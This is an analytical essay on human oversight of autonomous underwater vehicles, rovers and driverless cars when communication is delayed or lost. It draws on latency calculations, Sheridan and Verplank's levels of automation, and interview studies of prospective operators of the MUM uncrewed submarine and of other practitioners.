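# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles beyond communication range

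## Delay, lost contact and the kinds of human oversight

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot that travels underwater without a cable. Operators who send one under sea ice lose most of their ways of communicating with it. Before the dive, they can change its route, shorten the mission or cancel it. Once the vehicle is a few kilometres under the ice, radio cannot reach it and it cannot surface to contact a satellite. Sound is the only signal that travels far through water, and it may not get through. If the vehicle meets an uncharted ridge of ice, it will turn, stop or continue according to what people built into it before the dive.

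Human oversight of spacecraft, planetary rovers and driverless cars means dividing decisions between people and machines when the people are late, poorly informed or out of contact. These conditions can last from half a second to weeks. Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, and much of their vocabulary comes from undersea work. The disagreements are only partly technical, because operators often want a person to make a decision even where the communication link makes that impracticable.

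### Slow links, thin links and no link

Delay is the time a message spends travelling. Sound moves through seawater at about 1,500 m/s, so a message to an AUV 10 km away takes 6.7 seconds to arrive, about five times as long as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. A radio signal to Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. For a driverless car on a 4G or 5G mobile network, a packet of data usually takes some tens of milliseconds, although compressing and displaying video adds to that and a congested network can add a lot more.

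A low data rate is a different problem, because it limits what a person can know however long they wait. Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, ran trials in a Scottish sea loch using acoustic modems set to a maximum range of 3.5 km and able to send up to 13.9 kilobits a second. At that rate a 100-kilobyte photograph takes nearly a minute. At 100 bits a second, a plausible rate over a longer or noisier path, it takes more than two hours. So the operator gets a few numbers (position, depth, battery, perhaps a fault code) and has to imagine the rest. Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011), in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, a Canadian defence study, found that AUV operators commonly did not know even the vehicle's position or health during a mission, and that any basic telemetry commonly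 arrived tens of seconds late and could be inaccurate.

Vehicles can also lose contact entirely. Robb and colleagues say a typical commercial acoustic modem reaches several kilometres in good conditions, and an AUV can travel well beyond that. About every 26 months, the Sun passes between Earth and Mars, and mission teams stop sending commands for a couple of weeks. Cars lose the network in tunnels and on empty roads. Designers can forget how common these gaps are. When Robb and colleagues moved their control software from the simulator to a real vehicle, they found that the simulator had treated every AUV as permanently available over WiFi. They concluded that the code would have to handle vehicles that lose and regain contact.

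Equipment can solve some of these problems. In the loch trials, a small robot boat with a modem below the surface and a WiFi aerial above it passed messages between the AUV and a control room on shore. This doesn't work under ice, at least without a hole to work through. The older solution is a cable, which supplies a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) with power and gives its pilot a steady connection, but adds drag and can tangle. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024) reports that direct remote operation still accounts for over 75% of subsea deployments, so people evidently think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

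### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most writing on oversight describes the person's role with a few stock phrases whose meanings are not settled. In control engineering, a person "in the loop" has traditionally been physically part of the control system, like a pilot with a joystick who continuously sees and corrects errors. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use the phrase for a slower process in which the machine recommends an action and takes it only if a person approves. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, use it more loosely, for "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system." That wording could cover a person who never intervenes and a machine that acts without waiting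 for approval, which Hobbs and Li would call "on the loop".

A single work can also use these terms inconsistently. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, define a weapon with a human in the loop as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, and a weapon with a human on the loop as one whose action a human can override. Later they describe the safety drivers of test cars as being "in the loop". But a safety driver sits ready to take over from a car that is driving itself, and so is on the loop by the paper's own definitions. Abdullah and colleagues write of undersea systems that keep the operator in the loop without demanding continuous oversight.

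For vehicles with unreliable links, it is useful to classify human oversight by what the vehicle does when it receives no messages from the person. With a person *in the loop*, the vehicle takes consequential actions only when the person commands or approves them, so it takes none while the link is down. With a person *on the loop*, the vehicle acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene, so it proceeds unless it receives an instruction to the contrary. A person *in command* decides whether to use the vehicle, where, and within what limits, but cannot reach its individual decisions, so nothing the person sends affects the vehicle until contact returns. The terms have these senses from here on.

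Hobbs and Li call something close to the last arrangement "out of the loop", and think it may suit situations where regular communication with an operator is impossible. The EU guidelines' term, human-in-command, is better in one respect, because it conveys how much the person has already decided. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, make a related distinction between a machine's self-sufficiency (how far it can operate without outside help) and its self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). They illustrate self-directedness with a Mars rover that NASA engineers controlled tightly, which shows that a vehicle can be very far away and still have little discretion.

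### Whether an answer can arrive in time

Putting a person on the loop achieves something only if their "stop" can arrive while stopping is still possible. The time available is the intervention window. It opens when the vehicle first has an intended action to report, which is a person's earliest chance to learn of it, and it closes at the last moment when a command could still prevent the action. The condition for useful oversight is then a sum:

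reporting time + travel time out + human decision time + travel time back ≤ intervention window

Suppose the AUV is 10 km away, moving at 1.5 m/s, when its sonar detects an obstacle ahead. It sends a 32-byte (256-bit) report, which takes 2.6 seconds to transmit at 100 bits a second and another 6.7 seconds to arrive. The operator takes 10 seconds to decide, and the one-word reply takes almost no time to transmit but 6.7 seconds to reach the AUV. The vehicle travels about 39 m during these 26 seconds. If the obstacle was 60 m away when detected, the reply arrives with about 21 m to spare. If it was 30 m away, the AUV reaches it after 20 seconds, while the reply is still on its way.

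Here is the same sum for a car and a Mars rover. The car's figures are based on a good network and an operator who is already watching. The rover's are based on an average distance to Mars, a minute to transmit, and a team that needs only ten minutes to agree.

| | AUV, 10 km away | Car in a town | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the report | 2.6 s | 0.1 s | 1 min |
| Travel, both ways | 13.3 s | 0.1 s | 25 min |
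| Human decision | 10 s | 1.5 s | 10 min |
| Total | 26 s | 1.7 s | 36 min |
| Vehicle's speed | 1.5 m/s | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 0.04 m/s |
| Distance covered meanwhile | 39 m | 24 m | 86 m |

The rover's operators take some eighty times as long to respond as the AUV's, yet the rover moves only about twice as far before their response reaches it. The car has by far the best link of the three but may well have the worst problem. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to brake, so it has to start braking within 1.2 seconds, but the remote operator needs 1.7 seconds to respond. Even a perfect network would not make the response fast enough, because nearly all of the delay comes from the operator. A driver in the car would also struggle to brake in time.

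But if the same car has stopped behind a parked lorry and the question is whether to cross the centre line to get past, the window lasts as long as the car can stay there, which gives an operator plenty of time to answer. The window depends on the decision, so one vehicle on one journey will face some decisions that a person can make in time and some that nobody can. A Mars rover can stop and wait for instructions about almost anything, but a spacecraft landing on Mars can't wait at all. Its descent through the atmosphere takes around seven minutes, so when Mars is at an average distance, the lander has landed or crashed about five minutes before the first signal of the descent reaches Earth.

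Designers can therefore shorten the sum, with faster modems, nearer relays or an operator who already knows what the question will be, or lengthen the window, by making the vehicle slow down, hold its position or announce its intentions earlier. Hobbs and Li in effect use the length of the window to choose the kind of oversight. They recommend that a human approve each action when the choices are discrete and have long gaps between them, as in planning a trajectory, and supervise when human decisions may not be fast enough.

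The condition also helps with a question that Firlej and Taeihagh leave open. They imagine a weapon that picks its own target and gives the operator a very limited time to veto the attack, and they ask whether it should count as under human control. If that time is shorter than the sum, the operator has no more power over the attack than someone with no veto button. If it is longer, the operator may be able to stop the attack. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who see a late and partial picture make better decisions than the vehicle would. Time alone is also not enough for "meaningful human control", which requires people to take part closely and competently enough to be responsible for what a machine does.

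### Supervisory control

Steering by hand through a delay leads to overcorrection. The operator sees the vehicle drift, corrects, sees no effect yet, and corrects again, and then both corrections arrive. Supervisory control avoids this by moving the fast work to the vehicle. A person sets goals and limits at intervals, and the vehicle closes the control loops itself, measuring the results of its own movements and adjusting them many times a second. Delay still reduces how often the person can assign tasks and check on them, but it no longer makes the vehicle swerve.

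The standard treatment of the idea is Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms or propellers that a person controls from a distance. Verplank observed in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* that untethered submersibles of the time could do little more than follow simple pre-programmed or target-seeking paths. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs on the seabed on its own. The two engineers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore proposed a middle course of adding a modest amount of computing to the teleoperator and leaving the planning to people.

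SUPERMAN, an MIT manipulator system from the same years, is an example of the middle course. An operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt. The arm grasped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. A force above a set level meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. Once the force was below that level, the nut was free and the arm returned control to the operator. The operator had specified the task and how to tell when it was done, and the arm needed no message to make each turn.

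Later systems extended this to longer delays. *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space* (Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues, 2012) describes NASA software that lets a supervisor line up a series of commands so that the robot need not stand idle while messages travel. The supervisor's information about the robot is always out of date, so the software keeps a list of the sent commands that the robot has not yet acknowledged, simulates what the robot will do with all of them, and draws the expected path and end point on the screen. The supervisor can try out a new command from that predicted end point before sending it. The robot has to keep itself safe for at least the time a message takes to go out and back, because nobody else can respond to a problem sooner.

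### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a table of ten levels of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the table was a reply to the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. The levels are listed below in the condensed form that most later authors, including Johnson and colleagues, reproduce. The right-hand column matches them to the modes of oversight above.

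| Level | The computer's part | Person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
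| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | In command, at most |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | In command, at most |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | In command, at most |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | In command, at most |

The qualifier "at most" is needed because the table does not include whether anyone set limits beforehand. An AUV under ice that stays within a boundary its operators drew and a runaway machine could both be at level 10. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what a person learns afterwards, which matters for blame and for the next mission but cannot change the action.

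The communication link matters most at Level 6, and the wording of that level has changed. In the 1978 original, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list instead gives the human "a restricted time to veto". This drops the requirement that the human have enough time to intervene, so a system that allows half a second would qualify.

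Johnson and colleagues have broader complaints. The levels mix different kinds of thing, such as finding options, choosing among them and reporting back. They also imply a single scale from less to more autonomy, though it is not clear that each step up adds autonomy. For example, a computer that "offers options" may control most of the decision if the person has no other way of knowing what the options are. Finally, the original title confined the table to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that later writers tended to forget when they assigned one level to a whole machine. This last point seems to me the important one for vehicles out of reach, because within the same hour an AUV may trim its depth at level 10, steer round obstacles at level 7 and need approval at level 5 before it releases an expensive instrument. Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the levels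 more seriously than expected.

### A rule of thumb from Robonaut

Hambuchen and colleagues, whose robots included NASA's humanoid Robonaut, offer a rule for choosing the kind of control from the delay alone, which is easier to measure than an intervention window. Below 2 seconds, a person can operate the robot by hand. From 2 to 10 seconds, a person can still interact with the robot as it works, but it needs some autonomy, and they chose supervisory control for this range. Above 10 seconds, the robot usually needs full autonomy.

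These bands are a sensible guide to whether someone can steer. If the delay means the round trip, a robot on the Moon, at 2.6 seconds, falls just inside the middle band, and the AUV at 10 km, at 13.3 seconds, falls in the last one along with everything on Mars. The bands are a poorer guide to whether someone can oversee. The car's round trip of a tenth of a second puts it in the band for manual control, but the operator still cannot save the pedestrian. The Mars rover is far beyond 10 seconds, but its engineers can still approve each day's drive before it starts. "Full autonomy" past 10 seconds has to mean that the robot manages its own movements between messages. People can still keep some decisions, and Hambuchen and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

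### Withholding control

Operators therefore still have a choice when the total time needed exceeds the time available. They can let the vehicle decide, or they can withhold control, which means refusing to hand over the decision even if they must delay or abandon the mission. Withholding control is easily confused with keeping a person in the loop, but a person in the loop can no longer approve anything once contact fails. Operators who withhold control still refuse to let the vehicle decide at that point, and they accept the consequences for the mission.

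Withholding control from the AUV at the ice edge could mean keeping it within modem range, programming it to turn back at anything it cannot identify, using a cabled ROV with a shorter reach instead, or not launching. A rover team withholds control when it has the rover stop at a doubtful slope and wait for the next day's commands. A car company does so when its cars stand still until a person has looked at the scene, which also delays the drivers behind them.

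Ho and colleagues point out that, with so little telemetry, an operator has no guarantee that an AUV has executed its program, and that trust in these vehicles is commonly low as a result. An operator who cannot watch or correct a vehicle, and may not get it back, has reason to limit what it can decide on its own. But waiting for instructions is also risky, because an AUV that holds its position under the ice until an answer comes is using up the battery it needs to get out.

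## The case for keeping a human able to intervene

Some people want a human to be able to stop or redirect an autonomous vehicle at any point in its mission, even when the vehicle is hard to reach. They accept that a machine can steer, hold its depth and avoid obstacles, but some of them would give up the mission if no link allowed a person to intervene. *Trust your MUM* (Schmitz and Braun, 2025) reports this view, and much that conflicts with it, from 21 potential operators of a large German underwater vehicle.

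### The Modifiable Underwater Mothership

The Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM) is an uncrewed submarine made of modules the size of shipping containers. *Bridging XLUUV and MASS* (Rethfeldt, Klein et al., 2025) describes a demonstrator 26 m long, 7 m wide and 3.5 m high, with a top speed of about 4 knots (2 m/s). A fuel cell and a battery power it. Some modules drive and steer the vehicle, while others carry equipment for a particular job, such as an ROV, a drill or a launcher for smaller AUVs. The project aims to do civilian work, such as maintaining pipelines and doing research under Arctic ice. The shipbuilder, TKMS, has also shown mine-laying and scouting versions, according to Naval News' *TKMS Presents the Results of its 'MUM' Modular XLUUV Study*.

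On a typical mission, MUM leaves port on the surface and travels by itself to the work area, preferably submerged. There it releases a tethered buoy, which opens a satellite link to a control centre. Staff can then supervise the work and change the instructions of both MUM and its ROV. When the job is finished, MUM winds in the buoy and travels home alone. Staff therefore have a usable link in port and at the work site, but little or none in between. Under ice the buoy cannot reach the surface, so they lose the link at the work site too.

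The interviewees were judging a description of MUM, because the vehicle did not yet exist. Experience with the real vehicle might change their minds in either direction. TKMS once expected trials from mid-2024 (Kumar, *TKMS aims to demonstrate MUM XLUUV prototype from mid-2024*) and later planned a first sailing for 2026 (Ocean News, *TKMS Receives AiP from DNV for an Autonomous Unmanned Watercraft*).

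### How the interviews worked

Schmitz and Braun work at the German Aerospace Center, a partner in the project, and held the interviews between November 2022 and March 2023. *From Emergence to Acceptance* (Schmitz, 2025), a companion paper on the same interviews, lists the interviewees' fields as marine research, research and development, offshore energy, ship and traffic security, training and simulation, and remote monitoring. Their possible roles also varied. A marine biologist might use MUM to collect samples, a diver might work beside it, and a maritime pilot might guide it through restricted water.

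The questions were open-ended. For one, interviewees named three things fundamental to their trust in a technology, first in general, then in their own field, then in MUM. Schmitz and Braun analysed the answers using the Gioia method, in which researchers start from the interviewees' own words, group similar statements into themes, and gather the themes under a few broad headings. This method preserves reasons well but doesn't count them, so the results don't show how many of the 21 held a given view. Schmitz and Braun also say that the sample is small and not representative. The project aims for operators to accept MUM, so the researchers had a practical interest in what would win people over.

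### Why people wanted to keep control

Several interviewees doubted that anyone could prepare MUM for every situation it would encounter. One argued that a technical system may fail in a situation outside its training, and that people cope much better with disruption. Another said that the sea has so many variables that the possible scenarios are endless. One interviewee gave the example of a fire alarm, an emergency that raises several problems at once and requires somebody to decide which comes first. Another asked how an uncrewed vehicle would fulfil the duty to rescue people at sea.

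The interviewees also talked about "good seamanship", the standard of conduct that maritime rules expect beyond their specific instructions. One said it has no hard values and is closer to asking "How would I feel if I were in their situation?" Another thought the most complex thing to build into an autonomous vehicle was "what a person simply does based on a gut feeling". A third said that a skipper adjusts to the edge of a current, but that automation can only act on measurements and there was no way to measure such an edge.

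Unlike the other two examples, the example of the current is a reason to have someone aboard, who can feel the boat move. A remote operator relies on the vehicle's sensors just as the software does, so neither can detect a current that the sensors miss. A remote operator could, however, show consideration for other sailors, provided they had a decent picture of the scene and time to think.

One interviewee also objected to responsibility without power, saying "Whoever is in charge should also have full decision-making power," and adding that nobody would willingly take responsibility for a machine without complete control over it. This argument for intervention is incomplete, because relieving the operator of responsibility would also correct the mismatch. That would raise the question of whether anyone else could fairly take responsibility, which is the problem of the responsibility gap.

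Custom was another reason for keeping a human able to intervene. One interviewee knew of no system in shipping that overrides a human decision. Even an autopilot only holds its set course, including a course towards a rock. But a vehicle out of contact isn't overriding anybody, because nobody is giving it a contrary order. Under this custom, designers should not let a machine resist a captain, but they get little guidance on what it should do when no captain can reach it.

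The most persuasive example came from an interviewee who wanted operators to be able to override all of the vehicle's programming, "even if it means destroying the system". On a present-day ship, an alarm may warn the captain that the engine has lost oil pressure and will soon break down. The captain can keep it running anyway, sacrificing the engine to avoid a grounding or a collision. A machine that protects itself by default could make the wrong choice here, but a person can decide that avoiding the accident matters more than saving the machine. However, the captain is on board and can see the hazard, while an operator beyond communication range cannot.

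Many of the interviewees' other requests did not involve intervention. They wanted duplicate or even triplicate propulsion, sensors and navigation, and a vehicle that stays in a safe state after a fault. They wanted evidence from tests, components that had worked elsewhere, and a manufacturer that answers the phone at any hour. One said that a mistake a week would shatter trust. They also wanted to understand the vehicle's decisions, and one argued that asking for a person's opinion is pointless if that person cannot follow how the system reached its decision. This last request is harder to meet when people intervene over a low-bandwidth link, because explanations also use bandwidth.

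### Wanting both

The same people saw clear advantages in autonomy. MUM could reach places that people and ROVs cannot, survey large areas quickly, and take over dangerous or monotonous work. Operators could live at home and work on shore, which matters in an industry short of staff. Schmitz and Braun identify interviewees by code, so some of the interviewees' statements can be compared.

| Interviewee | In favour of autonomy | In favour of control |
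|---|---|---|
| W6658 | Under water, the vehicle can still make decisions when a disturbed link leaves people without information | Would not let the automation do the whole job without a human supervisor |
| R7321 | Seafarers could stay with their families, and fewer people would get hurt | Nobody will accept responsibility without complete control of the machine |
| V4679 | The vehicle can operate freely in open water where it endangers nobody | Questions whether people really want ships that act with nobody watching |
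| C7212 | Boring work leads people to make mistakes | A person must have the mandate to take over at any moment |

These views are partly compatible. V4679 wants the vehicle to have freedom in one place and expresses doubts about it in another, as people often do with a new colleague. W6658's two statements are harder to reconcile, because disrupting the communication link also disrupts supervision.

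One interviewee, who wanted to send vehicles into regions where an ROV cannot go, thought the demand for constant control defeated the purpose. If people want to monitor and intervene all the time, "then we can go straight on with ROVs", which already have a cable. Another called having an operator on the loop "a really nice story", but saw no chance of it under ice. Others knew about this conflict and still wanted extensive powers to intervene, some because of the mission's risk. Schmitz and Braun report that many participants preferred continuous monitoring and the option to intervene, even if some missions would have to wait. Some thought the technology would be ready for more autonomy in the medium or long term.

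Schmitz and Braun found no sign that people in the same occupation agreed, and suggest that the differences may come from the missions each person had in mind. That seems right. Most of the examples in favour of human control come from crowded water near the surface, with mixed traffic, canals and rescues. MUM would usually have a radio link there, but little time. One interviewee warned that a two-second delay in a canal could cause a collision, and a remote operator could easily take that long to decide. Under ice there may be plenty of time, since MUM can often stop, but no link. A remote operator can help most where there is both a link and time, which in MUM's typical mission is at the work site under open water.

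One interviewee described roughly this arrangement for MUM, which would avoid obstacles by itself on the way and, at the site, need only a short message permitting a particular action. The link would not allow the operator to pilot it or work its manipulator arms.

### Feeling in control of a vehicle out of range

The interviewee who wanted a stop button that works "no matter how much autonomy you have" also described a case where the button could not work. His ship would leave for another research area a few miles away, and he knew this would put the vehicle out of communication range. He said he could then no longer intervene, and added, "But that's my decision." Schmitz and Braun observe that he still saw himself as in control because he had chosen to deploy the vehicle.

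Perceived control, a person's own sense of how far they can influence the vehicle, differs from the actual power to do so. Other interviewees made similar remarks, and one said that people still determine, through programming, how the machine should decide. People can also feel they have less control than they do. Some interviewees saw warnings and decision support as interference in their own choices because the information on the screen shapes which options a person considers, even though the final choice remained theirs.

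Schmitz and Braun conclude from this that people give up actual control more willingly when they keep a sense of agency. This is plausible, but it rests on a handful of remarks, and nobody compared operators who had this sense with those who lacked it.

An operator's feeling of control does not seem to carry ethical weight. Suppose two operators make the same preparations and send identical vehicles along the same route under the ice, but one feels in control and the other feels helpless. Each vehicle hits a scientific mooring and wrecks it. The moorings' owners have lost the same equipment, and it would be strange to blame one operator more than the other because of how they felt. Blame depends on what the operators knew, what limits they set, and whether they could have refused to launch, all of which are the same in this example.

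The interviewee's feeling of being in command was accurate about the launch, because he controlled whether the vehicle went and roughly where. It would be mistaken if it extended to how the vehicle responds to something he had not anticipated. A disconnected stop button could produce the same feeling without making a mission safer or more acceptable. That feeling would do harm if it persuaded an operator to launch on a day when they would otherwise have stayed in port.

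The feeling of control might have some indirect value. A person who thinks of the launch as their own decision may prepare for it more carefully and be readier to answer for the result. They might also become complacent, and we cannot tell from the interviews which effect is larger. Developers who want acceptance should be wary of relying on this feeling, because it is much easier to provide than a communication link. Schmitz and Braun recognize the general danger, since they want trust to rest on properties of the system that operators can check.

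His example is awkward for the position he otherwise took. If he accepts that choosing to launch is sometimes enough, then his position requires a human to make an informed choice at the start, but not to be able to intervene throughout every mission.

### Space engineers who distrust the operator

For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams (2024) interviewed five space-robotics professionals from five companies in November 2023. The interviewees were people who design the systems, mostly former engineers who had become managers or executives. Only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. They often described a wish to intervene that they had noticed in others, whereas the MUM interviewees wanted that power for themselves.

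One of them said that people in the industry want humans in the loop and will want to feel that they can take back control, "even though from a safety perspective, it doesn't really offer anything." This person's company had let people abort its system's operations to increase trust, while knowing that an abort at the wrong moment could put everything at higher risk. The abort function can do damage because it really does stop the operation. If a spacecraft is closing in on a satellite, for instance, stopping halfway could leave the two drifting close together. Anyone arguing for a power to intervene therefore has to show that the vehicle has a safe state to stop in, as well as a link to carry the command.

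The interviewees also worried about hurried operators. One did not want them "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant. Another would not trust operators' decisions until they developed an intuition for how objects move in space. On one deep-space mission, the communication delay was an hour or more and the operations lasted only a few minutes, so the spacecraft had to do everything itself.

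Despite these concerns, the interviewees did not oppose human control. The one whose company had added the risky abort function thought it was worth having a person on the ground confirm a satellite's sensor readings. The one who worried about wasted propellant thought people would always be necessary because they sometimes understand a whole situation better than a computer does. The same person had given astronauts on a long mission work that did not need them, so that they would feel involved. That is a decent reason to give a crew work, but it doesn't show that their involvement makes the spacecraft safer.

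How much autonomy a mission gets also depends on cost. One interviewee said that developing autonomy for a one-off spacecraft means "spending $100 to save a nickel", and that people are "the cheapest computers that we have". So a mission may have a human operator simply because autonomy would have cost more. Another interviewee thought autonomy was the cheaper option, because a company that keeps people ready to intervene must hire and train them for something that rarely happens.

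Smith and colleagues recommend keeping people as supervisors and limiting direct intervention to cases that need it. In their conclusion, they go further and say that factors such as cost and human needs should take precedence even when human involvement is unnecessary or adds risk to the mission. Five interviews cannot support that rule. Someone's wish to feel involved is a poor reason to accept a greater chance of losing the spacecraft, and a much worse one if people are aboard.

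### Norwegian ships' officers

The Norwegian evidence comes from a much larger group. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg surveyed 2,016 bridge officers, the captains and mates who navigate ships, for his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026). Of these, 1,009 also wrote answers in their own words. Aalberg and his colleague Trond Kongsvik analysed the written answers with a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and identified 12 concerns.

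Science Norway's *Why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*, an article supplied by the researchers' university, lists the 12 with examples. Several closely match the MUM interviews. Officers asked for backup systems, manual control when necessary, and "people who can intervene when it fails". They asked who would evacuate the passengers and how a ship would cope with a total loss of power. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route, as human crews do. Officers with strong worries may have been more likely to comment, so the comments are better evidence of what the worries are than of how common they are.

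Aalberg found that these officers generally trust the automation already on board and treat it as an extended set of tools. They trusted a system more when it sailed as they would, in keeping with good seamanship. They were more suspicious of future autonomous vessels, and the officers most committed to their profession were the most suspicious. Aalberg suggests that some of this suspicion may come from an unspoken fear that the new ships will displace seamanship and professional judgement. Even if their objections are partly self-interested, the officers may still be right that someone has to get several hundred passengers off a ferry.

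Most of the survey's examples depend on having people on board, so they support the case for a crew more directly than the case for a remote operator. Even with a perfect radio link, someone on shore can't lower a lifeboat by hand or calm a passenger.

Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about losing their own skills. If a ferry sails itself every day, its captain gets no practice in bad weather or emergencies, and then has to take over in exactly those conditions. Schmitz reports that one of the MUM interviewees had the same fear about long periods of monotony followed by a sudden need to intervene quickly. This is a serious problem for the case for human intervention, and the people raising it largely support that case. As the vehicle improves, people intervene less often and probably get worse at it. Keeping a person able to intervene therefore means paying for regular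 practice, in simulators or by taking the controls on days when nothing is wrong.

### Extending the link

If a human must be able to intervene, engineers must also extend a communication link to wherever the vehicle goes. For a submerged vehicle, the hard part is getting a message through the water between it and the nearest aerial. Distance over land or open sea is a small part of the difficulty. In July 2025, a control centre in Australia took charge of XV Excalibur, the Royal Navy's 12-metre uncrewed submarine, while it was in British waters more than 10,000 miles away (Royal Navy, 2025).

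A tether gives the best connection, but the vehicle can go no further than its cable. An ROV also usually needs a crewed ship above it and tolerable weather. MUM's designers hope to avoid needing the ship by having MUM carry the ROV to the site, so that the ROV's cable only has to cover the last part of the distance. A thin optical fibre that carries data but no power would drag less than a full cable, but the vehicle would have to carry its own power supply and need a plan for when the fibre breaks.

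Surfacing needs no extra equipment except an aerial, but it takes time and energy. Suppose a vehicle works at a depth of 500 m and climbs and dives at 0.5 m/s. Each round trip to the surface takes about 33 minutes, so a vehicle that reports every two hours would spend more than a quarter of its time climbing and diving. The climb also delays each report, so an operator could use the link to choose the next area to survey, but not to prevent a collision at 500 m. On the surface, the vehicle has to avoid ships, and a naval vehicle quickly loses its stealth (The Maritime Executive, *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles*).

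A buoy on a line keeps the vehicle's aerial at the surface while the vehicle stays submerged. The line limits the vehicle's depth and speed, the buoy has to withstand waves, and it makes the vehicle easier to find. Rethfeldt and colleagues have MUM release its buoy on arrival and retract it before leaving, so MUM doesn't have to tow the buoy during the journey but has no satellite contact during that time.

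Seabed nodes are fixed acoustic stations that exchange signals with passing vehicles. A network of them at Plymouth, on England's south coast, provides positioning and communications for vehicles under test, in a three-year project that cost £1.2 million, according to Offshore Energy. The vehicle doesn't use energy surfacing. But the link exists only where someone has already installed nodes, so it suits a test range, a harbour or a pipeline far better than unexplored Arctic waters.

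Relay boats can go where the underwater vehicles are working, as the robot boat did in the Scottish loch trials. Britain is now trying smaller boats in larger numbers. SWZ|Maritime's *UKDI backs project on autonomous underwater sensing* (2026) reported in February that UK Defence Innovation, a government funding body, was paying three companies to develop a network that could pick up signals from vehicles like Excalibur. The boats, called C-Stars, are 1 m long and trail underwater microphones, according to Rozouvan's *ZeroUSV, Oshen, and MarineAI to develop communications for underwater platforms*. A 12-metre uncrewed boat, Oceanus12, carries them to the area and launches them. The C-Stars run on sail and solar power, and their maker, Oshen, intends each one to stay at sea for months, according to Janes.

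By August 2026, Oceanus12 had launched two C-Stars off Plymouth, and the next step was to launch four. Naval Technology reported that the British tests had so far covered only launch and recovery. The trial has not yet shown whether the boats can stay in contact with a large submarine.

Covering a square of sea 100 km on a side would take more than 300 boats if each could hear a vehicle 3.5 km away, the maximum range set for the modems in the loch trials. Naval Technology reports that Oshen makes 15 boats every six weeks. At that rate, building them would take well over two years, although the company plans to triple production. A longer range would reduce the number quickly, because the area each boat covers grows with the square of its range. A few boats could also travel with the submarine, but they would reveal its rough location to an enemy.

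Hydro International's *Collaboration on autonomous underwater sensing supported by UK Defence Innovation* notes that a continuous high-bandwidth link is detectable and potentially vulnerable. The partners have therefore planned a passive network, which listens without transmitting sound. It would help people on shore learn where the submarine is and whether it is working properly, but it would not let them intervene, because a command must also travel down through the water, and a boat that sends one by sound can give itself away. An operator who learned through the C-Stars that Excalibur was off course would still need another way to tell it to turn.

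## The case for settling the important decisions before departure

Operators who cannot reach Excalibur once it has strayed off course can still decide, before it sails, what it should do if it strays. Some engineers think this is enough control. In their view, people who choose a vehicle's mission, the area it may enter, the actions it may take and the conditions under which it must give up are in command for the whole voyage, even if nobody can reach it later. The MUM interviewee who still felt in control once the vehicle was out of range held a similar view, but a decision to launch settles very little by itself. The engineers' argument works only if people have also decided what the vehicle should do after launch.

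### Why an early decision can be the better one

Suppose an AUV is 10 km away under the ice and its battery is draining faster than expected. The operator has only a few delayed readings and must decide quickly whether the vehicle should continue. A week earlier, the same operator could have asked the engineer who built the battery, looked up how much energy earlier cold-water dives had used, tested different battery reserves in a simulator, and argued with colleagues about how much risk the data were worth.

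A decision made a week early can still take account of what happens on the day, because the team can write it as a condition. For example, the vehicle might turn back when its remaining charge falls to one and a half times the amount needed to get home. The vehicle measures its charge continuously, so this rule uses a more recent reading than the operator would get through the ice.

Deciding early also protects people from their own enthusiasm. Many cave divers turn back once they have used a third of their gas. They set that limit before entering the water because a diver looking into an unexplored passage is a poor judge of whether to go a little further. An operator with an expensive research ship waiting above and one more survey line to finish is similarly tempted to continue.

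The case for settling decisions early applies only to questions that somebody thought of beforehand, so its strength depends on the planners' method for finding those questions and recording the answers.

### Writing a mission as goals and branches

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, has worked on such a method since the 1990s. Its first AUV, Phoenix, carried software that reasoned from general rules, because the researchers assumed they needed artificial intelligence to replace a submarine's commander. Phoenix worked at sea, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove this kind of reasoning correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed chart of steps, which let them check the programming by going through every possible outcome. This history comes from *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*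 (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon.

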